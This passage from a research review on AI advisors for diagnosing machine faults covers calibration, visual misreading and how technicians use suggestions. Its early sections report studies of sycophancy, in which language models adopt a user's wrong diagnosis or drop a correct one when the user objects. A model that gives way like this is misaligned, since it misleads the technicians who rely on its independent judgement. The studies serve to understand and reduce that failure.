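For example, suppose the technician gives the pump a 50% chance of being worn, and an advisor that hasn't heard this suspicion names the pump in 80% of cases where it is worn and 10% of cases where it isn't. If this advisor names the pump, the chance that it is worn rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89%.

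Now suppose the advisor has been told of the suspicion, and switches to the pump in 30% of the cases where it would have named something else. It then names the pump in 86% of cases where the pump is worn and 37% where it isn't, so its agreement raises the chance of a worn pump to only 70%. A technician who treats the answer as an independent opinion will be much too confident. Disagreement is still just as informative, because if the advisor names another cause, the chance of a worn pump falls to 18% whether or not it had been told of the suspicion.

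*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing heavy-vehicle software. To make agreement informative, the system runs several language-model analysts in separate sessions with different methods, then counts their agreement as support for a diagnosis. But the analysts all investigate the same incident, so an error in the original report could mislead them all.

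An advisor can do more harm by confirming a wrong answer than by disputing a right one. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 students matched rotated images, received a computer's answer, and could then change their own. They did worst when the computer confirmed a wrong first answer. A technician with a wrong diagnosis also has little reason to look further once the advisor agrees, although matching images differs greatly from repairing machines.

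The most detailed recent measurements of how users mislead AI advisors come from medicine. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one, as an experienced technician's wrong guess usually is. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did better, adopting the plausible alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

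Even when the patient only expressed doubt and didn't name a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. A remark like "I don't think it's that" could therefore be enough to make an advisor drop a correct diagnosis. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, so these rates may not apply to an advisor that reasons before answering.

The evidence from machines is more limited. Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess to ten of their forum problems, and their system chose the suggested cause in two of them, though ten cases are too few to estimate a rate. The system was built to treat a user's guess as a possibility to investigate, so an ordinary chat assistant might do worse.

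An AI advisor's tendencies to agree with a user's suspicion and to back down when the user objects seem to have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model already deferred to claims in the prompt before it was trained as an assistant. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but present in every model after the later training. Fixing one problem may therefore leave the other.

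An advisor should still take into account what the technician suspects. An experienced technician is often right, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models give way to users more often when their own first answer was wrong. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a right suggestion from a student raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, by up to 14.7%, and a wrong one lowered it by up to 15%. With those figures, considering the user's suggestion improves accuracy on average if the user is right slightly more than half the time.

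But the technician probably suspects the pump for a reason, such as a whine that wasn't there last week. The advisor can compare that whine with the sound of a worn pump or a clogged filter, but it can do much less with only the claim that the pump is to blame. Some good hunches are hard to put into words, so the suspicion is still worth hearing after the technician has described the observations.

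### Reading photographs

A photograph shows the machine without the technician's interpretation, but the advisor can still misread it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

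That share is partly due to the choice of questions, since 58% included an image and the researchers had picked questions that some model got wrong. But the kinds of mistakes are relevant to repair work. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. Partly hidden objects were another recurring problem. A photograph of an engine bay can pose all three problems if it shows an angled valve handle, a row of similar connectors and a hose partly hidden by a bracket.

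More reasoning is a poor remedy for misread images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently right answers fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a different test of visual reasoning, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, and the most common single cause was missing a decisive visual cue. Neither test used photographs of broken machines.

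In the trials Kelly and colleagues ran before choosing the final questions, people did best on the visual questions, where the models did worst. A technician standing at the gauge should therefore read it and type the number, and the photograph can serve as a check.

### Keeping the sources apart

Three design rules follow from this evidence, although nobody seems to have tested them together with technicians.

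The first is to keep the specialist's output visible alongside the language model's own diagnosis. In Kim's chemical plant study, when the two independently gave the same diagnosis, it was right at least 88% of the time. When they differed, the specialist was right at most 75% of the time, so a further check was more useful. An advisor that blends both into one paragraph hides from the technician whether they agreed. The language model also has to make its diagnosis before it receives the specialist's, because otherwise their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

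The second rule is to ask for observations before suspicions. The advisor can rank the causes from what the technician saw, heard or measured, and only then take in the technician's suspicion and compare it with that ranking. If the technician volunteers a suspicion at the start, the software can hold it back from the language model until the first ranking is ready. Asking questions first takes time. Ten technically trained people who tried Marozzo and Liò's questioning system gave it 4.5 out of 5 overall but 3.0 for time efficiency, while an assistant that answered at once got 3.0 overall and 4.8 for time efficiency. The questions may not be worth the time for a two-minute filter change.

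The third rule is to record which inputs somebody or something measured and which are only reports or conclusions. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) does something similar for old maintenance logs, keeping recorded observations apart from a model's interpretations of them. For the overheating machine, the record might look like this:

| Input | Where it came from | How it could be wrong |
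|---|---|---|
| Over-temperature alarm | Measured by the machine's sensor | The sensor has failed |
| Casing at 96 degrees | Measured by the technician with an infrared thermometer | The technician aimed at the wrong spot |
| "Pump OK" | Reported by the technician, method unknown | The technician only heard it running |
| "Bearing damage, outer ring" | Concluded by the specialist model | The fault is outside its categories |
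| Filter replaced last month | Reported in a work order | The order doesn't say whether this helped |

The third line lets the advisor ask a specific question, which is whether someone measured the flow or only heard the pump running. A measured flow would nearly rule out the pump as the fault, but the sound of it running would not.

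## Answering, criticising or suggesting the next test

Even if an advisor ranks the possible causes of a fault as well as the evidence allows, its designers must still decide what to show the technician. They could present the top-ranked cause as a diagnosis, or keep the ranking in the background and use it to comment on the technician's own idea, propose a test, or choose which readings to display. Each choice changes how the technician continues the search, so the same ranking can lead to different repairs.

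### Four roles for one advisor

An advisor that *gives a diagnosis* names the most likely cause. One that *critiques* waits for the person's diagnosis or plan and comments on it. One that *suggests the next test* proposes something to measure or inspect and leaves the conclusion to the person. One that *displays the evidence* arranges the readings and records to show how they fit together, but does not give a diagnosis.

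Suppose the infrared thermometer has confirmed that the machine is hot. The chances are now 48% for a clogged filter, 32% for a worn pump, 3% for a failed sensor and 16% for something else. The technician suspects the pump and is about to order a new one.

| Role | Sample message | Left to the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a diagnosis | "The likeliest cause is a clogged filter. Replace the filter." | Deciding whether to believe it |
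| Critiquing | "A worn pump would explain the heat, but nobody has measured the flow. There is about a two-in-three chance that a new pump won't cure this." | Revising the plan |
| Suggesting the next test | "Run the flow test before ordering a pump. It costs 100 euros and will show whether the pump is worn." | Running the test and drawing the conclusion |
| Displaying the evidence | "Machine's sensor: 97 degrees. Infrared thermometer: 96 degrees. Coolant flow: not measured. Filter: not inspected." | Everything else |

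The pump costs 2,000 euros and there is a 68% chance that it isn't the cause, so ordering it now would waste 1,360 euros on average. The flow test is therefore well worth its price, even though the pump isn't the most likely cause. A technician who doesn't believe the diagnosis in the first row would still order the pump, because that message doesn't mention the test.

Suggesting a test is less neutral than it can look compared with giving a diagnosis, because the choice of test depends on which causes the advisor includes in its ranking. If the ranking omits the cooling fan, the advisor won't suggest checking it. A display isn't fully neutral either, because someone has to choose what it shows.

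### Woods's argument against answering machines

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, made the best-known case against the first role. He described a hypothetical "computer consultant" that resembled many systems of the time. The user starts a session, enters the data the machine prompts for, and accepts or overrides its solution. The makers count the machine a success if its solutions are usually correct. Woods argued in four steps that this was the wrong measure.

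1. The machine controls the session. The person fetches data for it and, at the end, has to filter out its errors.
2. The person remains responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the solution. If a mistaken override would cost them dearly, they may never override. Otherwise they may find grounds to reject everything.
3. Telling good solutions from bad ones takes skill. People keep a skill by using it, and this arrangement gives them little chance to.
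4. The person and the machine together may therefore do no better than the machine alone, and perhaps worse.

He concluded that computers should help people reach a decision instead of making it for them. Critiquing and graphic displays were two ways to do this.

Woods also drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of an advice service for university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the human adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually fixed a problem, but often not the one behind the user's question. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. However, these users were experienced, which could also explain why the sessions went well.

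The argument rested mostly on analysis. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, and he raised the loss of skill as a question. The argument's first three steps are claims about how people work with a machine, and each can be true of one advisor but not another.

### Fetching data for the machine

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians with different amounts of experience diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. The program's designers had given the technicians the role of gathering data. If every case had gone as the designers expected, the technicians would only have had to follow the program's instructions and enter the results.

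Cases left this path when an instruction didn't specify exactly what to do, when the equipment was in a condition the program didn't allow for, when someone made a mistake that the program then built on, or when the situation was beyond the program's competence. To get back on course, technicians had to know the equipment, though the program's designers hadn't expected them to need that knowledge.

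Technicians who took an active part did better than those who passively followed instructions. An active technician could notice that a request made no sense given the last reading and go back to look for the error, while a passive one continued without correcting it. The active technicians may also have already been more capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much a passive technician would gain from being told to take part.

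In *Expert systems in (inter)action* (2000), Jack Whalen and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied a telephone support centre for copiers, where employees used an expert system but couldn't see the caller's copier. Employees had to turn the caller's description into terms the system could use, then put the system's questions in words the caller could understand. The researchers criticised developers for trying to put nearly all the necessary knowledge into the system and leaving the user with little more than data entry and retrieval. Employees needed some understanding of copiers just to enter the right data.

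Language models have weakened the first step of Woods's argument. They accept free descriptions, so a caller's "grinding noise near the paper tray" no longer has to match a phrase in a database. A technician can tell the model that an earlier reading was wrong and ask it to start again from that point. Woods wanted an advisor that could answer questions such as what an action would do and what side effects it would have, and current assistants will at least attempt to answer both. Connected machines also send some of their data directly to the advisor.

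Some advisors still keep the machine in control. John Deere's assistant, with its one-click resolutions, is close to Woods's hypothetical consultant. But machine control isn't always harmful. In Breda and colleagues' medical trial, the symptom checker that let the user lead was the least accurate. Who asks the questions may matter less than whether the person can redirect the diagnosis when an answer or instruction goes wrong.

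### Responsibility, power and skill

A six-month trial at Alaska Airlines, which began in mid-2020, gives some evidence on the second step. Dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground, accepted 32% of the suggestions from an AI route planner called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. Woods had feared that people would either follow all of a machine's advice or reject all of it, but the dispatchers accepted some suggestions and not others.

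Dispatchers could easily override Flyways because it suggested improvements while they were already planning a route, so they still had a route to use if they ignored a suggestion. A technician facing a stopped machine may have no plan to fall back on. The figure also doesn't show whether the dispatchers were right to reject the suggestions they did.

An employer can, in practice, take away technicians' power to override the advisor without changing the software. Suppose a workshop requires a written explanation when a technician departs from the advisor's diagnosis, but not when they follow it. Following a doubtful diagnosis then becomes safer for the technician, though it may not be safer for the machine. An employer who wants technicians to use their judgement has to treat reasonable decisions that turn out wrong the same way, whether the technician overrode the advisor or followed it.

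The third step, about skill, is plausible but unproven. The Berlin students kept their diagnostic skill, but they had the aid for only a few hours. Woods noticed that some developers didn't want to provide good explanations because a technician who learned from the explanations might leave and compete with the company. Such developers have a commercial reason to build advisors that don't improve their users' skill.

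### Commenting on the person's own diagnosis

DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, points out in an introduction to critiquing systems that such systems can work with limited knowledge. For example, an advisor can flag that nobody has measured the flow even if it can't explain why a machine is hot.

The best experiment comes from blood banks, so it is only an analogy for machine repair. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist identifies the antibodies in a patient's blood from a pattern of reactions, ruling out candidates as a technician rules out faults. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists with a critiquing system to others with no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses. If the system had no effect, a gap this large would occur by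 chance less than five times in a million.

The group published a fuller account in *Human Factors* in 1999. One of the four cases lay outside the system's competence, and technologists who had the system did no worse on that case than those without it. This is encouraging because an advisor is most likely to do harm on cases beyond its knowledge. People who have already worked through a case can check a bad comment against their own reasoning.

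The control group had no support, so the experiment shows that critiquing is better than no support, but not whether it is better than giving the technologists a diagnosis.

Critiquing also has drawbacks. The technician must state a diagnosis before receiving any help, which is slow for a routine fault and impossible for a novice with no idea where to start. The technician may also take silence as approval. An advisor that comments on most plans may not comment on a particular one because the plan is sound or because the advisor has no information about the fault.

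### How an early suggestion changes the search

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared different amounts of help on the same problems. Thirty airline pilots rerouted flights around storms, ten with each of three designs. In the first, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer to find a route within them. The third had both functions and also suggested a route as soon as the case opened. Like diagnosis, choosing a route involves comparing several possibilities using incomplete data.

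| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose the more efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who could only sketch stayed further from it. They had to build the route one leg at a time. At one junction they zoomed in, saw that the direct leg ran close to the forecast storm, and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and decided it was fine. Both kinds of route were reasonable.

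The second case favoured the computer. Four of the sketching pilots went south, where the storm looked smaller but the wind was against them. They used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display, so having access to the evidence that mattered didn't help them.

In the third case, the computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms. When the route appeared automatically, four of ten pilots accepted it. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes arrived at the same poor route. The group's report for NASA, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describes one design as causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim for so few pilots, because a difference at least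 this large would arise about 30% of the time even if the designs had no effect.

How the pilots came to accept the poor route is more informative than how many did. Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out alternatives, so they were not just obeying the computer. Several built a western route, saw moderate turbulence near its end, rejected it for that reason alone, and went back to the computer's route without questioning the forecast behind it. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

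A technician could make the same mistake with a diagnosis. If the advisor names the filter first, the technician may consider the pump, find one reading that doesn't fit, and return to the filter without checking whether all the readings fit that diagnosis. Looking at alternatives helps only if the technician tests the advisor's diagnosis as hard as the others.

The evidence that timing matters goes a little beyond these ten pilots per group. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, which covers 27 dispatchers as well as 30 pilots, concludes that a recommendation given early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation and compare solutions.

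Layton and colleagues didn't recommend removing the search function. Without it, one pilot in the third case chose a route that used 24% more fuel than the sensible one. They proposed that the computer find the best route in each direction and let the pilot compare them. For the overheating machine, this would mean showing the best explanation involving the coolant circuit beside the best one involving the sensor or the electrical supply. They warned that people might then fixate on the options offered, much as people did with the shortened fault trees.

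### Asking questions or looking at a display

Chat assistants let people ask for evidence instead of searching a screen for it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers, who were managers rather than technicians, either a chat assistant or a *dashboard*, a screen of charts and tables. Each person completed three manufacturing tasks, each of which required combining more pieces of information than the last.

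People found the chat assistant less mentally demanding overall, and they finished the easier tasks faster with it. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface led to consistently more accurate decisions, and people did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions. Their self-rated skill with data made no reliable difference to these results.

This fits the two kinds of question that come up during a repair. A technician who wants to know the normal coolant pressure needs one number, and asking is quicker than finding the right page. A technician tracing the coolant around the circuit needs to compare readings at several points and remember where they change from good to bad. A diagram shows all the readings at once, while in a chat the earlier ones scroll out of view. The experiment didn't involve a physical machine, so applying its result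 to repairs is an inference.

Some designs combine a verdict with the evidence. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a control-room display with the top diagnosis in a yellow panel. Operators can select it to see other candidates and their confidence levels. They can also check which variables are behind the diagnosis and whether the sensors seem sound. The display shows how well the plant's state matches the conditions for starting each candidate abnormal operating procedure, and how much time remains before the reactor would shut down automatically.

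This gives operators much more information than a diagnosis alone. But they see a single diagnosis first and the alternatives only if they ask. If the early suggestion affects operators as it seems to have affected the pilots, those who most need the alternatives may be the least likely to open them. Cho and Lee describe the design but report no trial of it, so nobody knows yet how operators would use it.

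### When the machine does better alone

A critic could easily use Woods's fourth step to argue against him. If a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, the remedy could be to remove the person from the decision instead of giving them a better role.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the advisor is right in a share *p* of cases. The person rejects a share *f* of its right answers and catches a share *h* of its wrong ones. To keep things simple, every wrong answer caught leads to the right diagnosis and every right answer rejected leads to a wrong one. Together they are right in this share of cases:

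*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

This is higher than *p* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, a technician might catch half of the advisor's errors and reject one in ten of its right answers.

| Advisor alone | Advisor and technician | Effect of the technician |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 8 points better |
| 90% | 86% | 4 points worse |
| 97% | 88.8% | 8.2 points worse |

The technician is equally skilled in every row. As the advisor improves, the technician has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. To reject more wrong answers than right ones, the technician must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when the advisor is right 90% of the time, and more than 32 times as likely when it is right 97% of the time.

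The strongest recent evidence for leaving more to the machine comes from medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published that month in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

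Woods wanted people to stay in charge of working out the problem, but MAI-DxO worked it out itself. If an advisor for machine faults outperformed technicians by a similar margin, asking them for their own diagnosis first would mean starting from the less reliable one. Critiquing would then need a justification other than accuracy, such as keeping technicians in practice.

The study compared the system with physicians working without it, though, so it doesn't show that a person would have made the system worse. In a simulated case, ordering a test also produces the result, but on a factory floor someone has to remove the housing, put the probe in the right place and read the gauge correctly.

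Highly automated control rooms resemble the simulation more closely, because sensors deliver most of the readings without anyone fetching them. When the automation is reliable and covers the fault, an operator who steps in may only cause a delay or make a mistake. Answering can also work well there when a person stays in charge. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* reports that a system that quickly suggested likely procedures made diagnosis easier for control-room operators and reduced their errors. In Berlin, too, all the diagnostic aids clearly helped when they were right.

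Woods's argument therefore fails against the opposing case when the machine receives its data directly, has handled that kind of fault before, and does better in tests on such faults without a person's corrections. Cho and Lee list reasons why a plant may not meet these conditions. A diagnostic model can behave unpredictably in situations missing from its training, a faulty instrument can mislead it, and a model trained on a simulator may do worse on the real plant.

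### Hands, local knowledge and responsibility

In the calculation above, the technician uses judgement to decide which of the advisor's answers to reject. Testing the machine is a much more reliable way to decide. The flow test exposes every wrong diagnosis of a worn pump and never rules out a right one, so it improves on even an advisor that is right 97% of the time. Whether the test is worth its cost of 100 euros is a separate question. The technician's ability to test the machine is the main reason why results from simulated cases don't settle who should do what in a workshop. The advisor may be better at diagnosis and still need someone to test the machine to find out whether its answer is right.

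A technician may know something that changes the diagnosis and isn't in the advisor's data, such as that a contractor worked on the pump on Tuesday. An advisor that gives a diagnosis without asking can't take this into account, and a technician who only accepts or rejects the diagnosis has no chance to mention it. Such knowledge is a reason to leave the decision with the technician, but a weaker one once the technician has shared it with the advisor.

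Being answerable for a repair doesn't make technicians better at spotting the advisor's errors, but it does mean they need a way to check the diagnosis and the authority to stop before opening a live cabinet or running a damaged machine. An employer who withholds these leaves technicians to take the blame for a decision that the advisor in effect made.

The advisor's best role can change several times during one repair. In the example, the advisor first criticises the plan to buy a pump and suggests the flow test. If the test shows that the pump works, the chance of a clogged filter rises to about 71%. A new filter is cheap and quick to fit, so the advisor can then name the filter as the likely fault and let the technician replace it.

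If the machine still runs hot with a new filter, there is about an 83% chance that the cause is not on the advisor's list. The only listed cause left is a failed sensor. Showing the technician every reading, the parts already ruled out and the measurements nobody has taken would now be more useful than naming that cause, because the technician might notice one that isn't on the list.

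## How an advisor should express uncertainty

A technician has to judge how far to trust an advisor. If the advisor writes, "I am 80% sure that the pump is worn," the technician can't tell what the remaining 20% represents, even though the figure looks precise.

### Four doubts in one number

An advisor's uncertainty may be about which cause is likely, whether the list of causes is complete, whether the inputs are right, or whether the manual fits the machine. Each kind of uncertainty calls for a different next step.

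| Doubt | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cause is likely | A clogged filter would also explain the heat | A flow test |
| Whether the list is complete | Nobody has considered the cooling fan | Inspecting parts that aren't on the list |
| Whether the inputs are right | The technician may have aimed the thermometer at the wrong spot | A second reading with another instrument |
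| Whether the manual fits | The manual may describe last year's pump | Checking the serial number |

After the infrared thermometer reads hot, the chances are 3% for a failed sensor, 48% for a clogged filter, 32% for a worn pump and 16% for something else. An advisor that considers only the three named causes would divide the 16% among them, giving the filter 58%, the pump 38% and the sensor 4%. Those figures are right only if the cause is on the list. The fault-tree experiments showed that people tend to overlook causes missing from a list, so the advisor should state the 16% separately.

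Doubt about the inputs can change the figures a lot. The 3% chance of a failed sensor assumes that the advisor receives the thermometer reading correctly. If it takes the reading from a photograph and confuses hot with normal one time in four, the chance of a failed sensor after a "hot" reading is about 20%.

An advisor's confidence in its diagnosis of a pump means little if it doesn't account for the chance that the advisor misread the gauge. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) tested 24 language models on 2,922 gauge-reading tasks from real industrial sites, and the best model got both the value and the unit right in only 25.7% of cases. Models gave some of their wrong readings with high confidence, and often supplied a value when the picture didn't show enough to read one. These results don't show how often a diagnosis would go wrong, because a slightly wrong reading may still be good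 enough to tell hot from normal.

An advisor can also correctly identify the cause of a fault but recommend the wrong fix. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested an assistant that diagnoses failures in cloud software, so its results apply to machine repair only by analogy. In one staged fault, the assistant correctly found that the system was trying to load a software package that didn't exist, but then recommended a command for the wrong package store. A single confidence figure for the whole answer would have been too low for the diagnosis or too high for the fix.

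### Calibrated and still useless

An advisor is *calibrated* if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that prove right. For every confidence level *p* that it uses:

P(the diagnosis is right, given a stated confidence of *p*) = *p*

Of all the diagnoses that it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right.

Calibration alone doesn't make an advisor's confidence useful. Suppose two advisors each diagnose the same 100 machines and get 70 right. The first gives a confidence of 70% every time. The second gives 90% for 60 machines, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% for the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first doesn't help the technician choose which diagnoses to check. With the second, a technician who checks only the 40 low-confidence diagnoses will catch 24 of the 30 errors.

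*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is knowing the average error rate, from discrimination, which is knowing which answers are wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first advisor scores 0.5 and the second 0.79.

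Published scores for language models on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so the second advisor is reasonably representative. Its confidence ratings are useful, but six of its wrong diagnoses still have a rating of 90%.

### What 80% justifies

Replacing the pump at once costs 2,000 euros. Testing first costs 100 euros for the flow test, plus 2,000 euros for a new pump if the old one is worn. If the chance of a worn pump is *p*, testing first costs 100 + 2,000*p* euros on average.

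| Chance that the pump is worn | Replace at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2,000 euros | 740 euros |
| 80% | 2,000 euros | 1,700 euros |
| 95% | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros |
| 98% | 2,000 euros | 2,060 euros |

Testing the pump before replacing it is cheaper whenever the chance that the pump is at fault is below 95%, so even a well-calibrated estimate of 80% doesn't justify the advice "replace the pump". The technician finds out whether the pump was the cause by either testing or replacing it, so any further search starts from the same point.

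If a test costs *t* and the repair costs *c*, testing first is cheaper when *p*, the probability that the repair is needed, is below 1 − *t*/*c*. If the flow test meant stopping a production line and cost 600 euros in all, the threshold would fall to 70%, and 80% would be enough to order the pump. For a filter that costs 40 euros to replace and 30 euros to inspect, the threshold is only 25%, so at 48% the technician should replace it without inspecting it. Woods asked in 1985 whether users should act on a machine's most likely answer or weigh the likelihood of each answer by its consequences. In this example, the filter is the most likely cause, but a mistake about the pump would cost the technician the most.

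Good calibration matters most when an error would move the advisor's estimate across one of these thresholds. If an advisor gives the pump a 60% chance of being the fault when it should give 40%, the technician should still run the flow test. But if the advisor gives 97% in cases where it is right only 85% of the time, a technician who trusts that figure will replace pumps immediately for 2,000 euros each, when testing first would have cost 1,800 euros on average.

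### How well language models know when they are right

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how well a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it diagnoses broken machines. The closest evidence comes from developers who decided not to rely on stated confidence. Senja and colleagues had the model in their prototype state its confidence, but the answers were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same fault, so they used a fixed rule instead. In the heavy-vehicle system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, the analysts don't score their own hypotheses either. A separate language model compares them on points such as how much of the evidence each explains.

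In a water engineering test reported in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), the model GLM-4-32B rated its confidence in each answer. It was right 74.4% of the time when it gave a rating of 5, but only 34.8% when it gave a 4. The ratings were informative, but a reader would hardly guess that answers rated 4 were less than half as accurate as those rated 5. Woods had noticed a similar problem in older systems. Their confidence values often only ranked the answers, but were displayed as if the distances between them were meaningful.

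ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the models by the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

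Five of the models scored worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing among the four options and always stating 25%. This doesn't by itself show that they were poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how often a model is right. The perfectly calibrated advisor that always gives 70% would score 0.21, also worse than the guesser. But no calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that its confidence was badly wrong. Makers have released stronger models since, but an advisor may run on a small, cheap one.

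A model's average calibration can hide how its calibration varies with task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, reports that the models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same holds for fault diagnosis, an advisor will be overconfident about the unusual faults for which technicians most need help.

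*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model was cautious overall, but not when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted. In those cases, its confidence averaged 72.8%, and it was right in four of nine trials. The study is only an analogy for fault diagnosis, but a clogged filter and a worn pump are similarly hard to tell apart because they share most of their symptoms.

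At the other extreme, some models give almost the same confidence to everything. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small language model that runs on the user's own device, as a technician without a network connection might need. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. An advisor should therefore not compare its own diagnosis with the technician's by rating its confidence in each. This bias is compatible with models' tendency to give way to users, because a model can overrate its answer and still drop it when somebody objects.

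Makers can correct some of a model's overconfidence. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) uses *temperature scaling*, which suits specialist models because they produce a numerical score for each fault. For example, the standard formula turns scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three faults into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the model has been overconfident on past cases, the maker first divides every score by a number above 1, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 gives 63%, 23% and 14%. The maker chooses the temperature that best fits a set of cases with known faults. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more realistic but doesn't improve the diagnosis, because the faults stay in the same order.

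Language models may also have better information about their own accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to this signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made it much better calibrated. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

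### How people read an advisor's confidence

Good calibration helps only if the technician can tell from the answer how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 301 people read a language model's explanation and judged how likely its answer was to be right. The probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see, distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The judgments of people who read the models' usual explanations had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

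Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's judgements were closer to the model's real accuracy, but people didn't choose more right answers themselves. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer than the model's, whereas a technician who doubts a diagnosis can test the machine.

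The wording an advisor uses to express doubt also affects how much people rely on its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which a language model's use of "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "There is an uncertainty, but..." did. Such phrases apply to the whole answer, but a long answer can contain both solid and doubtful statements.

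Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and a second saw a single score for each answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words in red. People could also follow links or search the web.

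| | No uncertainty shown | Per answer | Per relation | Per word |
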